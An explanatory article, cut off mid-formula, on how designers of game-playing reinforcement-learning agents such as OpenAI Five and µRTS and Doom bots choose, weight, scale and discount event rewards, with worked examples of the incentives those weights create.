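# Hand-designed reward shaping in game-playing reinforcement learning: how event rewards are chosen, weighted and tuned

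## What a game-playing agent learns from, and why a win is often too little

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a reward, which is a number scoring what just happened, and gradually changes how it acts to collect higher rewards. Researchers have long tested agents on video games, which are inexpensive to run and usually have a clear winner. But a long match produces a result only once, at the end, which gives the agent little to learn from. Designers therefore also reward the agent for events along the way, such as a kill, a captured tower or a unit of gold, and they choose the amounts largely by judgement. Researchers call this practice reward shaping.

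Dota 2 can illustrate most of the terms used here. Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a "hero", who gains gold and experience from fighting and grows stronger over the match. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building inside the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play the game with a reduced set of heroes and a few items removed. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions by two games to nil.

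### States, actions and rewards

The state is the whole situation of the game at one moment, including where every unit stands, how much health it has and who owns what. A Dota player sees only part of the state, because fog covers the map wherever the team has no units or buildings nearby. At each step, OpenAI Five received an observation, a list of about 16,000 numbers covering roughly what a human player could find out. It then chose an action, such as moving to a spot or casting a spell at a particular enemy, from between 8,000 and 80,000 options, depending on the hero.

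The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on its observations. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes, and five copies of the network played the five heroes. The network gave each available action a probability, and the system drew one at random according to those probabilities, so the agent kept trying different actions even when its policy had settled.

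To know which way to change them, the training program needs a reward function, the rule that gives the agent a number at each step. The plainest one for a competitive game pays +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. The agent does not try to maximise the reward of the next step. It maximises the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and counts later ones for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

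Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 received two steps ahead adds 0.81 to the return.

In long games, small differences in γ matter a great deal. OpenAI (2018) expressed γ as a half-life, the amount of game time over which a future reward loses half its weight. The half-life is 46 seconds when γ is 0.998 and five minutes when γ is 0.9997. OpenAI raised γ from the first value to the second during one training run. A typical match lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made some 20,000 decisions per game. At the opening move, a win at the end of the match therefore has about one four-hundredth of its full weight under the longer half-life and practically none under the shorter one. Designers accept some discounting because distant rewards depend on so much besides the current action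 that giving them full weight makes the return very noisy.

### How training changes the policy

Most modern systems learn a value function as well as a policy. The value V(s) is the average return the agent would receive if it started in state s and followed its current policy. The training program can improve its estimate of this value at every step, without waiting for the game to end. It moves V(sₜ) towards rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Over many games, these updates pass information about the result back from the closing moments to earlier and earlier states.

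OpenAI also trained a separate predictor of OpenAI Five's chance of winning, in much the same way. Its output shows how such an estimate can reflect good and bad events long before a match ends. In the first game against the world champions, the predicted chance dropped about five minutes in, when the humans killed several heroes in quick succession. It rose to 95 per cent at around 18 minutes, after OpenAI Five had killed three human heroes in a row.

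Training uses the value function as a yardstick. An action's advantage, A, measures how much better things went after it than the value function had predicted. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the others. In symbols, they move the parameters in the direction given by the average of

Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. OpenAI Five used a popular version called Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy and then makes the actions that did better than expected more probable. So that no single batch can swing the policy too far, it removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (20 per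 cent, in this case) away from its old value.

OpenAI Five trained by playing against itself, which is called self-play. It played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, which OpenAI included to prevent what it calls "strategy collapse". In self-play the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the difficulty rises as the agent improves. The system started from random parameters and played about 180 years' worth of Dota a day. In the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. Within several hours they had begun to gather gold systematically, and after several days they consistently used basic human strategies.

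### Two ways in which a win is too little

A reward given only for the final result is the standard example of a sparse reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the term more generally as a reward that is zero for almost all states and actions. Such a reward can be correct and still be very hard to learn from.

One problem with rewarding only a win is that the agent may never achieve one. An untrained policy acts roughly at random, and if success takes ten correct choices in a row with four options each time, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until then, every return is zero, which gives the policy gradient no information about which actions to favor. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) reports this problem in µRTS, a simplified strategy game made for research. In one task, the agent earned +1 for each combat unit it produced and nothing for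 anything else. To produce one, it had to gather resources, build a barracks and then order the unit. The average score over ten training runs was 0.00. Agents that also earned rewards for gathering and building produced 9.57 units on average, so the algorithm was capable of learning the task.

Another of their tasks paid +1 for each valid attack on enemy units, which stood on the far side of the map. Agents trained on the sparse reward averaged 3.30 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 5.04. Three runs scoring 11 and seven scoring 0 would give those figures, and the best methods in that experiment also reached 11. It looks as though some runs found the enemy by chance and learned quickly, while the rest never found it.

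Self-play partly eases this problem in a two-sided game. Unless a match between two copies of the agent ends in a draw, one copy wins and receives +1, whereas a beginner facing a fixed expert would only lose. Dota 2 still poses the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions caused a later result. A team's five heroes make 20,000 decisions each, or 100,000 in total, and the match produces a single win or loss. OpenAI points out that most of those decisions have little effect individually, while a few, such as when to teleport across the map, can matter strategically. When the result is the only reward, the policy gradient cannot distinguish between them within a single game. If a team wins despite a disastrous opening, the update tends to make those opening moves more likely along with all the others.

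Averaging over many games eventually separates the effect of an action from luck, but it can take millions of games. Suppose that retreating slightly earlier from a certain kind of fight raises the chance of winning from 50 to 50.1 per cent. Detecting that difference by counting wins would take about two million games with the earlier retreat and two million without it. OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota a day, or about two million games at 45 minutes each, so it would have needed two days of play to evaluate this one habit. Real training is more efficient, since the agent tries out many habits in the same games and the network generalises from one situation to similar ones. The value function also helps, although it has to learn from the same rare results and its estimates are close to guesses at the start.

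Discounting adds to the problem by shortening the time over which a reward can credit earlier actions. Berner and colleagues measured this time as a horizon, H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount factor. They took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against its former self rose, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons they tried, which were between six and twelve minutes. Even those horizons cover about a quarter of a match at most, so for most of the game the win lies beyond the horizon.

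Event rewards address both problems. Even a clumsy agent will sometimes kill something or pick up gold, and the reward arrives within seconds of the actions that led to it. Berner and colleagues say they used a more detailed reward than winning because it makes credit assignment easier. A win alone can sometimes be enough, since OpenAI trained a simpler one-against-one Dota agent that way, though far more slowly.

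### What designers want, what they write down and what they get

An agent rewarded for gold and kills as well as wins is no longer maximising wins alone. It helps to distinguish between the true objective (what the designer wants from the agent), the reward function the designer writes, and the behaviour that training produces.

The true objective for OpenAI Five was to maximise its chance of beating professional human players. Besides winning, the reward function had terms for events such as hero deaths and resource collection. Even the term for winning applied to games against copies of the agent, which stood in for professionals. Early in training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over building up resources, so it tended either to win in under 20 minutes or to lose slowly, often after more than 45. The reward function had no term for group fights as such. Berner and colleagues think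 the reward probably influenced the style of play, but say the style is hard to analyse rigorously.

An agent can play badly because its reward doesn't match the objective, or because training fails to find behaviour that earns the reward. In Huang and Ontañón's example of the first problem, a chess program that gets +1 for every piece it captures might learn to take as many pieces as possible and lose the game. The µRTS agents that never built a combat unit had the second problem. Their reward matched exactly what the experimenters wanted, but training found no way of earning it. The reward an agent collects shows which problem it has. If the reward is high while the agent keeps losing, the reward function is at fault, and more training will probably make the play worse. If the reward is low, the agent has not learned to earn it, and more training or better hints may help.

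An agent can win even when its reward function is wrong. When OpenAI's Dota agent first beat amateur teams, its code contained a bug that gave a hero a large negative reward for reaching level 25, which is an achievement in the game.

An old rule of thumb in reinforcement learning is that a reward should specify what the designer wants done and leave the agent to find out how. By that standard, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. Designers who add rewards for in-game events knowingly break this rule so that the agent learns in a reasonable time.

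### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The term "shaping" is older than the computer programs. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, traces it to the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill, where the psychologist B. F. Skinner first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943. Skinner and his colleagues wanted a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited for a swipe to reward, but none came, an early example of the sparse-reward problem. So they rewarded anything that faintly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just a look at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of its box.

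Robot researchers took up the word "shaping" in the 1990s. In *Robot shaping*, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti (1994) trained simulated and real robots, and got their best results when the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour they wanted. They still explained the term by reference to the incremental training of animals in their 1998 book, also titled *Robot shaping*.

Current definitions of shaping mostly leave out the stages. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) keeps the link to animal training but describes shaping as supplemental rewards that make a problem easier to learn. Murphy writes it as r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is what the designer adds. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on shaping rewards automatically for several agents at once, extends the term to replacing the original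 reward altogether.

The change of meaning matters in practice. Skinner stopped rewarding a mere look at the ball once the pigeon could do better, so the early rewards were gone by the time the bird could bowl. An added term F often stays in place throughout training, and the agent keeps maximising it together with the original reward r. The final policy may therefore differ from the one r alone would have produced, unless F has a special form known as potential-based shaping.

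## Choosing which events to reward

The extra term F usually begins as a list of events. A designer can draw up the list by working backwards from the condition that ends the game to the steps a side must complete first. To reach the enemy ancient, a Dota team has to break through towers and barracks. For that it needs strong heroes, who have to collect gold and experience and stay alive. The game's software can detect each of these steps, so the designer can reward any of them. Even a beginner completes the early steps often, but they are weaker evidence of who will win.

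The exact behaviour that earns the reward also matters. A designer who wants an agent to fight could reward it for killing an enemy, for each point of damage it deals, for every second it spends facing an enemy, or for pulling the trigger. An agent that maximises its return will treat these as four different tasks.

### What a reward can pay for

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these rewards and penalties in a single reward function. The game, built at the publisher Electronic Arts, is a shooter in which two teams of two fight over a small zone. A team wins once it has held the zone for eight seconds in total, and it loses half its progress whenever one of its members dies. If neither team has won after a minute, the match is a draw.

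The agent received a reward of 10 for a win and -1 for a defeat. Rewarding outcomes stays closest to the true objective, but when a game can end in a draw, the designer still has to decide how to value a draw relative to a win and a defeat. If a draw is worth 0, an agent with these rewards should give up a certain draw for any gamble with a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning. If the penalty for defeat were also 10, the agent should require a better than even chance.

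It also received 3 for a kill and 1.5 for picking up a health pack. Discrete events like these are easy to detect, but every instance of an event earns the same reward. That was a drawback in Hollow Knight, an action game whose hero can hurt enemies in several ways. Most earlier agents for the game earned +1 for hitting an enemy and −1 for taking damage, which *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found to be suboptimal. Its agent earned a reward in proportion to the damage it did, measured in multiples of a basic attack's damage. There was no penalty for being hit. Instead, training treated a hit as the end of the game, so the agent lost all the reward it could still have earned. The researchers saw no sign of the agent sacrificing itself for a little extra damage, which this reward might have been expected to encourage.

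Designers can reward partial progress by tying reward to changes in a quantity, such as damage or distance. Hösch and colleagues added 0.05 for each point of damage dealt, subtracted 0.05 for each point taken, and gave a small reward for closing the distance to a target. An agent that repeatedly approaches a target and backs away can keep collecting reward unless backing away subtracts as much as approaching adds. *Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent for the shooter Doom whose main job was to kill opponents. Its reward also tracked changes in its health, and the researchers made gains and losses cancel out so that the agent would not neglect fighting to protect its health.

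A reward can also accumulate over time. The agent in the Electronic Arts game received 0.02 for every step it spent in the zone and up to 0.005 for facing an enemy, and it lost 0.002 on every step regardless of what it did. Rewarding a condition encourages the agent to stay in it, which is suitable when the condition is itself the aim, such as holding the zone. A fixed penalty per step encourages the agent to hurry, but only if it can end the game sooner. In a match of fixed length, the total penalty is the same for every policy, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another. If the penalty stops while the agent is dead, the agent has a slight incentive to die.

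Finally, the agent lost 0.01 for each shot and 0.02 for each jump, whatever the result. A reward or penalty for taking an action arrives immediately, so it poses no credit assignment problem. But the agent has complete control over it, and can collect the reward by pressing a button constantly or avoid the penalty by never pressing it. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) report that their first Doom agents fired all the time, so as to hit any enemy that walked into the line of fire. The agents kept firing when the penalty for using ammunition was small, and never fired when it was large. Lample and Chaplot concluded that the agents could not reliably detect enemies. If so, no penalty per shot could have taught them when to shoot. Training the network to detect enemies on the screen as well as to play improved its performance dramatically.

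### OpenAI Five's list

OpenAI Five's rewards use several Dota terms. Creeps are small computer-controlled soldiers that march along three paths, called lanes, between the two bases. A "last hit" is the killing blow on an enemy creep, which earns the player gold. A "deny" is the killing blow on a friendly creep, which keeps the enemy from getting the last hit. Mana is the energy that heroes spend on spells. The table shows the weights that Berner and colleagues published, grouped by what each one rewards.

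| Kind of payment | What it pays for | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Discrete event | Death of the hero | −1 | Hero |
| | Death of the courier, which carries items from the shop | −2 | Team |
| | Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| | Last hit | −0.16 | Hero |
| | Deny | 0.15 | Hero |
| | Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Team |
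| | Unlocking stronger "mega" creeps by destroying the last enemy barracks | 4 | Team |
| Change in a quantity | Experience, per unit gained | 0.002 | Hero |
| | Gold, per unit gained | 0.006 | Hero |
| | Gold, per unit spent on items without using the courier | 0.0006 | Hero |
| | Health, as a fraction of the hero's maximum | 2 | Hero |
| | Mana, as a fraction of the hero's maximum | 0.75 | Hero |
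| | Health of the ancient, as a fraction of its maximum | 5 | Team |
| Part quantity, part event | Towers of tier 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 and 2.25 | Team |
| | Shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| | Barracks | 6 | Team |
| Time in a condition | Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Hero |
| Action merely issued | None | | |

A "team" reward went to all five heroes. For towers, shrines and barracks, two-thirds of the reward arrived gradually as the building lost health and the last third when it fell, so an attack that the defenders stopped halfway still earned something. Before the agents received any rewards, the training program subtracted the other team's average reward, reduced the amounts as the match went on and shared them among teammates.

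A hero earns no reward for the act of attacking or casting a spell. Casting a spell that drains all of a hero's mana reduces its reward by 0.75, which it earns back as the mana returns, so in the short run the agent has reason to cast the spell only when the effects earn more than that. The agent also earns reward for every unit of gold it gains but, unlike with mana, gives none back when it spends or loses the gold. Deducting reward for spending would have penalised the hero for buying equipment, which is what the gold is for.

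The team wrote this list once, at the start of the project, based on its members' familiarity with the game. They chose things that players generally agree are good, made minor tweaks when new versions of Dota came out, and found that their first choice worked fairly well. In 2018, OpenAI described the entries as mostly the measures people use to track how they are doing: net worth, kills, deaths, assists and last hits. The table has no separate entry for assists (helping a teammate get a kill).

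Most of the tweaks made after the 2018 version of the list were small. The weights for health, mana, gold, experience, kills, deaths and buildings are the same in both versions. The total reward for destroying an undamaged ancient and winning is also the same, at 10. The 2018 list gave 5 for draining the ancient's health, 2.5 for its collapse and 2.5 for the win, and the later list merges the last two into a single 5. The lane penalty is probably unchanged too. It is 0.02 in the 2018 list and 0.15 per second in the later one, but OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second, so 0.02 per action would equal 0.15 per second.

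Among the entries that did change, the reward for a deny fell from 0.2 to 0.15, and the courier, the Aegis and gold spent were added. At least two of these additions probably followed changes in the game the agents played. In August 2018 the team moved from several couriers to a single one, whose death is a greater loss. The Aegis comes from Roshan, a powerful monster that was not yet in the agents' game when OpenAI described the system that June.

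The reward listed for a last hit changed sign, from +0.16 to −0.16. Berner and colleagues explain that a last hit already earns a large reward through gold and experience, and that the deduction lowers the total to about 0.4. Gold and experience alone must therefore contribute about 0.56, so a last hit would have been worth about 0.72 under the earlier sign. Unless one of the two lists has the sign wrong, this was a large change, because heroes kill creeps throughout the match.

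A kill has a negative entry, −0.6, for the same reason. A hero who kills an enemy hero also gains gold and experience, so the kill still earns a net reward. If it brought 300 units of each, the hero would earn 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience, leaving 1.8 after the deduction. The killer also benefits from the victim's losses, because the other team's average reward is subtracted from each hero's own. The negative entry reduces the reward only for kills, whereas lowering the weights on gold and experience would have reduced the reward for every other way of earning them too.

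Health also needed special treatment, because a hero with little health left is in much more danger from the next blow than a healthy one. A reward in plain proportion to health would treat the two blows alike. OpenAI Five's reward function instead values a hero with a fraction x of full health at

h(x) = (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2.

The formula gives 1 at full health, about 0.72 at half health and 0 at death. With a weight of 2, a hero therefore loses about 0.56 in reward with the first half of its health and about 1.44 with the second. The difference is greater at the extremes, where losing the first tenth of health reduces the reward by 0.10 and losing the last tenth reduces it by 0.44. Healing restores the same amounts, so a badly hurt hero has much more to gain from retreating to recover than a lightly wounded one. A hero who goes from full health to death loses 2 for the lost health, plus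 1 for the death itself. The team set the curve once and never tuned it.

### A strategy game and a shooter

Most projects have far less computing power than OpenAI, so the events they reward have to produce results with less training. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play full games of µRTS, the simplified strategy game in which agents rewarded only for building combat units had never built one. They rewarded every step from gathering resources to winning.

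| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss | +10, 0 or −10 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |
| Issuing a valid attack | +1 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 |

Huang and colleagues picked these weights by hand "with very little tuning". The small reward for a building makes sense, since a barracks is useful only for the units it produces, and an agent with a large reward for building might fill the map with barracks. The reward for attacks is larger than it looks. An attack takes five frames, and the agent receives its reward on the first of them, whether or not the attack hits. A single unit that attacked without pause for 100 frames would collect a total reward of 20, twice the reward for winning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can collect more reward from such useful behaviour than from winning. They still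 kept the reward for a win at 10, because in their experience very large rewards can make learning worse.

To guard against being misled, they also scored each game +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They did not train on this score, but they used it to choose the best of the four training runs for each version of the agent. After about 60 hours of training on one machine, their best agent could beat every competition program they tested it against, on a single map. It typically gathered resources with two workers, sent other workers to destroy the enemy base early, and moved on to combat units later.

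*ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes the Doom competitions of 2016 and 2017, in which programs fought each other in a free-for-all and could see only what a human player sees on the screen. The measure of success was "frags", the number of kills minus the number of suicides. *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning* (Wu and Tian, 2017) gives the reward weights of F1, the program that won one of the two tracks in 2016.

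F1 earned 1 for a kill and lost 1 for a death. It also lost 0.05 for each point of health lost and earned 0.04 for each point regained. Losing all 100 points and dying therefore reduced its reward by 6, as much as six kills added, although the contest deducted nothing from a player killed by an opponent. Wu and Tian presumably added this strong incentive to survive because a dead player scores no kills, but the size of the penalty was a guess about how much survival helps.

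Ammunition had the opposite imbalance. F1 lost 0.04 for each round it fired and earned 0.15 for each round it picked up, or more when it was running low. Firing and replacing a round therefore earned it a net 0.11, and doing so nine times was worth about as much as a kill. In this game the loop probably did little harm, because good players also tend to keep shooting and looking for more ammunition.

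Other terms kept F1 moving. It lost 0.03 for each action that moved it less than a set distance, and earned a tiny amount for the distance it covered. F1 took roughly ten actions a second, so standing still for three or four seconds lost it as much reward as a kill earned. The training program read F1's position from the game engine, which F1 could not access during the contest. A reward function can use such information because the agent doesn't need the reward after training.

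F1 won 10 of the 11 games it entered and scored 35 per cent more than the runner-up, but the reward list was not the only reason. When Wu and Tian trained directly on the contest map against eight of the game's built-in opponents, the agent did not learn to play sensibly, so they started it on a simpler map against slow, weak enemies. They also added hand-written rules that adjusted some of the finished agent's actions.

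The runner-up, Lample and Chaplot's program Arnold, had separate networks for fighting and exploring. The fighting network received rewards for kills and for picking up items, and penalties for suicide, losing health and shooting. The exploring network received rewards only for items and distance travelled, and a penalty for walking on lava. A single network had tended to wait in one part of the map for enemies to appear, and using two networks reduced this tendency. Hösch and colleagues later divided their rewards among four skills. Their retreat skill received 10 for a health pack and nothing for a kill. With separate lists, the designer does not have to decide how many health packs a kill is worth, but the program then needs a separate mechanism for choosing which skill to use.

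### Testing the usual advice

A common way to choose which events to reward is to use the statistics that human players watch. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, and the system's victory over the world champions is evidence in the method's favor. The rewards also did not lead OpenAI Five to pursue those statistics above all else. In June 2018 the professional commentator Blitz judged its last-hitting to be about average for a Dota player, although last hits were rewarded. OpenAI was impressed by how it prioritized, because it often gave up gold to gain control of the map, as professionals do.

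But these statistics are useful to people because kills and gold usually go with winning in human play, and that link can break when an agent trains to raise the statistics themselves. In the Electronic Arts game, the agent that trained on the full reward list had the best ratio of kills to deaths of the three kinds of player, at about two to one. It still won only 17 per cent of its matches against a hand-written program that died two and a half times for every kill, and 19 per cent against a team whose skills a language model selected from moment to moment. People who played against the agent said that it kept its distance and shot at them from outside the zone. Hösch and colleagues attribute its poor results to a lack of coordination. The three kinds of player differed in much besides their rewards, so the comparison does not prove that the reward list was to blame, but it does show that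 a player can have a high ratio of kills to deaths and still lose most of its matches.

OpenAI's list had a smaller gap of this kind. While looking into a fault, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the new version beat the old one in about 55 per cent of games. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the agent won more often.

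Designers also try not to reward the same thing twice. *Optimal Use of Experience in First Person Shooter Environments* (2019) describes a Doom agent that had to survive in a maze by collecting health packs. Its reward was the change in its health, plus 100 for each pack. A pack restores nothing at full health, so the first reward is then zero, but the agent still gets 100 for collecting it. The agent lost health at regular intervals in that maze, so the extra reward mostly encouraged useful behavior. In a game where packs are scarce and teammates need them, it would teach the agent to waste them.

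It is hard to avoid all double rewards, because events in a game cause one another. OpenAI Five earned reward for gaining gold and a further tenth as much for spending it in certain ways. The µRTS agent earned one reward for harvesting a resource and another for the unit it bought. A more practical rule is to add up all the rewards that one event leads to and check the total, as OpenAI's designers did for kills. A similar sum shows that the Electronic Arts agent could earn more from fighting than from winning. In a typical match it dealt 240 points of damage, which at 0.05 a point earned it 12, compared with 10 for winning, and it received further rewards for kills.

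The old advice to reward results rather than methods has the most mixed record. OpenAI Five's lane penalty clearly targeted a method. At one stage of training, the five heroes were moving together in a single lane, which worked well in the short term but gave up the resources of the other two lanes. The designers therefore randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes in each training game and penalized it for leaving them until a randomly chosen time in the game. When they later trained agents with and without the assignments, they found little difference, and Berner and colleagues concluded that the assignments might not have been necessary.

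Smaller projects have found it more useful to reward methods. Lample and Chaplot found it very helpful to reward their exploring network for distance travelled, because the network then covered the map sooner and stopped turning in circles. *Sample Factory* (2020) describes Doom agents that were penalised for switching weapons too often, which sped up the early stages of training. The µRTS agent was rewarded for an attack before its outcome was known. These rewards and penalties steered agents early in training away from useless behaviour, or towards actions they might not have tried often enough on their own.

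In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) gave their agents no reward function, only a description of the state they should reach, which the designer still has to supply. These agents did at least as well as agents with detailed hand-made rewards on 12 of 18 tasks, and worse on the other six.

The benefit of rewarding a method may depend mainly on how long the agent can train. OpenAI's one-against-one Dota agent learned "creep blocking", in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, with the help of a special reward. A two-against-two agent later learned to creep block without any such reward, after a team member left it training while he was on holiday.

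## Setting the weights: exchange rates, time and teammates

Each event on the list needs a weight, and the weights act as exchange rates between events. OpenAI Five lost 1 point of reward for a death and earned 0.006 for each unit of gold, so about 167 gold made up for a death, ignoring the health it lost. A win offset five deaths and was worth about 833 gold.

Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best. If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number k, the return of every policy grows by the same factor:

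k r₀ + γ k r₁ + γ² k r₂ + … = k (r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …)

The policy with the highest return before the change still has the highest return after it. Adding the same amount to every step's reward can change which policy is best, because an agent may collect more reward by making the game longer.

Exchange rates do not necessarily carry over from one game to another. Tencent's mobile game Honor of Kings is played much like Dota 2. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that played it one against one, with rewards modelled on OpenAI Five's. The agent earned 0.008 per unit of gold, and each kill added −0.5 to the rewards for the gold and experience it brought. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of the game for researchers. Its suggested weights for health, gold, mana,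 kills and deaths are identical to OpenAI Five's, but a unit of gold may buy more in one game than in the other, so the same weight can put a different value on what the gold buys. Agents trained with either paper's weights beat the game's built-in opponent within hours, which suggests that the weights don't have to be exact for play at that level.

### How large the numbers should be

The common factor k doesn't change the best policy, but it can determine whether training finds that policy. The policy gradient multiplies each adjustment by the action's advantage, so rewards a thousand times larger make the gradient a thousand times larger. The value function also has to predict numbers a thousand times larger, and its errors grow in proportion. Some training methods partly compensate, but a given learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, usually suits only a limited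 range of reward sizes. Updates overshoot when the rewards are too large, and the policy hardly changes when they are too small.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested the effect of reward scale directly by multiplying the rewards of the same task by 0.001, 1 and 1,000. A2C, a widely used policy-gradient method, collapsed at the largest scale. The researchers then added PopArt, which keeps recent statistics on the values a network is learning to predict and rescales those values to a standard size. This rescued the agent at 1,000 but not at 0.001.

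Reward scale is a particular problem when one program has to learn many games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used the same algorithm and settings on seven Atari 2600 games, whose scores vary greatly in size. During training, every positive reward was replaced with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which is known as reward clipping. This made it easier to use one learning rate for all seven games, but the paper acknowledges that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that rewards of 1 and 1,000 then look the same, even if they come from very different situations.

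In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is worth at least four times as many points as a pellet. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), an agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts, whereas one trained with PopArt instead of clipping learned to hunt them and scored higher. In the same experiments, typical gradient sizes across 57 Atari games varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping, almost 10,000 with clipping and less than 100 with PopArt.

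Clipping still works well in many Atari games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the games' design, which often happens to suit an agent that collects as many rewards as possible regardless of their size. But rescaling can give good results without discarding the sizes. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent was trained on all 57 games. PopArt's rescaling raised its median score from barely 60 per cent of the human level to 110 per cent with clipped rewards, and from close to zero to 101 per cent with unclipped ones.

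Clipping can do more harm when a designer has chosen the exchange rates carefully. In the µRTS list, it would reduce the 10 for a win and the 4 for a combat unit to 1, the same as the reward for harvesting a resource. Dividing every reward by the same number preserves their ratios. PPO usually divides by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of rewards varies. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that such scaling helped a simple policy-gradient method when its value function received 1 or 10 updates per round of training, but made no significant difference with 100. The benefit therefore seems to come from more accurate value estimates. OpenAI Five's training program also divided rewards by a running standard deviation, so the 5 for a win mattered only in relation to the other weights.

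Even with this kind of scaling, a designer cannot make the reward for winning as large as they like, because the more it outweighs the other rewards, the less they can help the agent learn. Huang and colleagues kept the reward for winning at 10 in µRTS because very large rewards seemed to hurt learning, and they suspect that this problem is why others clip or normalise rewards. If they had raised it to 10,000 and then divided all rewards by a running standard deviation, the reward for harvesting a resource would have shrunk to almost nothing, and the noise from wins and losses would have drowned it out. The agent would in effect have been learning from a sparse reward again.

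### When waiting beats winning

Whether a win is worth enough also depends on the discount factor. Suppose an agent can win now and receive a reward of W. It could instead collect a reward of c from other events and win one step later, for a return of c + γW. Waiting is better when

c + γW > W, which means c > (1 − γ)W.

If the win reward W is 10, stalling breaks even when it earns 0.1 per step at γ = 0.99, but only 0.003 per step at γ = 0.9997. A longer horizon lets smaller per-step rewards make stalling worthwhile, because delaying the win reduces its discounted value by less.

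The same threshold applies to longer delays. An agent that collects c on each of n steps and then wins has a return of

c (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) + γⁿW.

This exceeds W under exactly the same condition, and then grows with n, so an agent that gains by waiting one step gains more by waiting two. A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to wait, since the agent can stall until the last moment and then win.

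The rule assumes that the win stays available and the income continues, but in a real match the opponent may recover. If each step of waiting carries a probability p of losing the chance to win, and the agent earns no reward after that, the threshold rises to (1 − γ(1 − p))W. With W at 10 and γ at 0.9997, a risk of one in a thousand per step raises the threshold from 0.003 to 0.013. If the income will soon run out, it can justify only a short delay.

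Within those limits, the rule is a quick way to check a list of weights. In µRTS, a unit that attacks without pause earns a reward of 1 every five frames, or 0.2 per frame. If the agent acts on every frame and γ is 0.99, the unit earns twice the break-even amount for as long as it has something to attack.

For OpenAI Five, the calculation is easier in seconds. With a horizon of H seconds, waiting is better for the agent when it collects more than W / H in reward per second. Berner and colleagues had raised the horizon to 840 seconds by the end of training, and the reward for a win was 5. The threshold was therefore about 0.006 per second, the reward for one unit of gold. This calculation leaves out some of OpenAI's corrections to the rewards, and those corrections generally make waiting less attractive.

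At the start of a match, a short horizon is the greater problem. With a half-life of five minutes, a reward of 5 for a win 40 minutes away adds only 5 / 2⁸, or about 0.02, to the return. A last hit is worth about 0.4, or 20 times as much. The half-life here comes from the 2018 version of the system and the weights from the final version. With the final horizon of 840 seconds, the win would add about 0.29, which is still less than one last hit.

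At the start of a match, the agent learns mostly from event rewards. Raising the discount factor γ makes the distant win count for more, but the agent then loses less by delaying a win that is within reach, so no single value of γ solves both problems.

### Correcting for opponents, time and teammates

OpenAI made three corrections to the event rewards. One was to subtract the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's own:

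rᵢ = ρᵢ − mean(enemy rewards)

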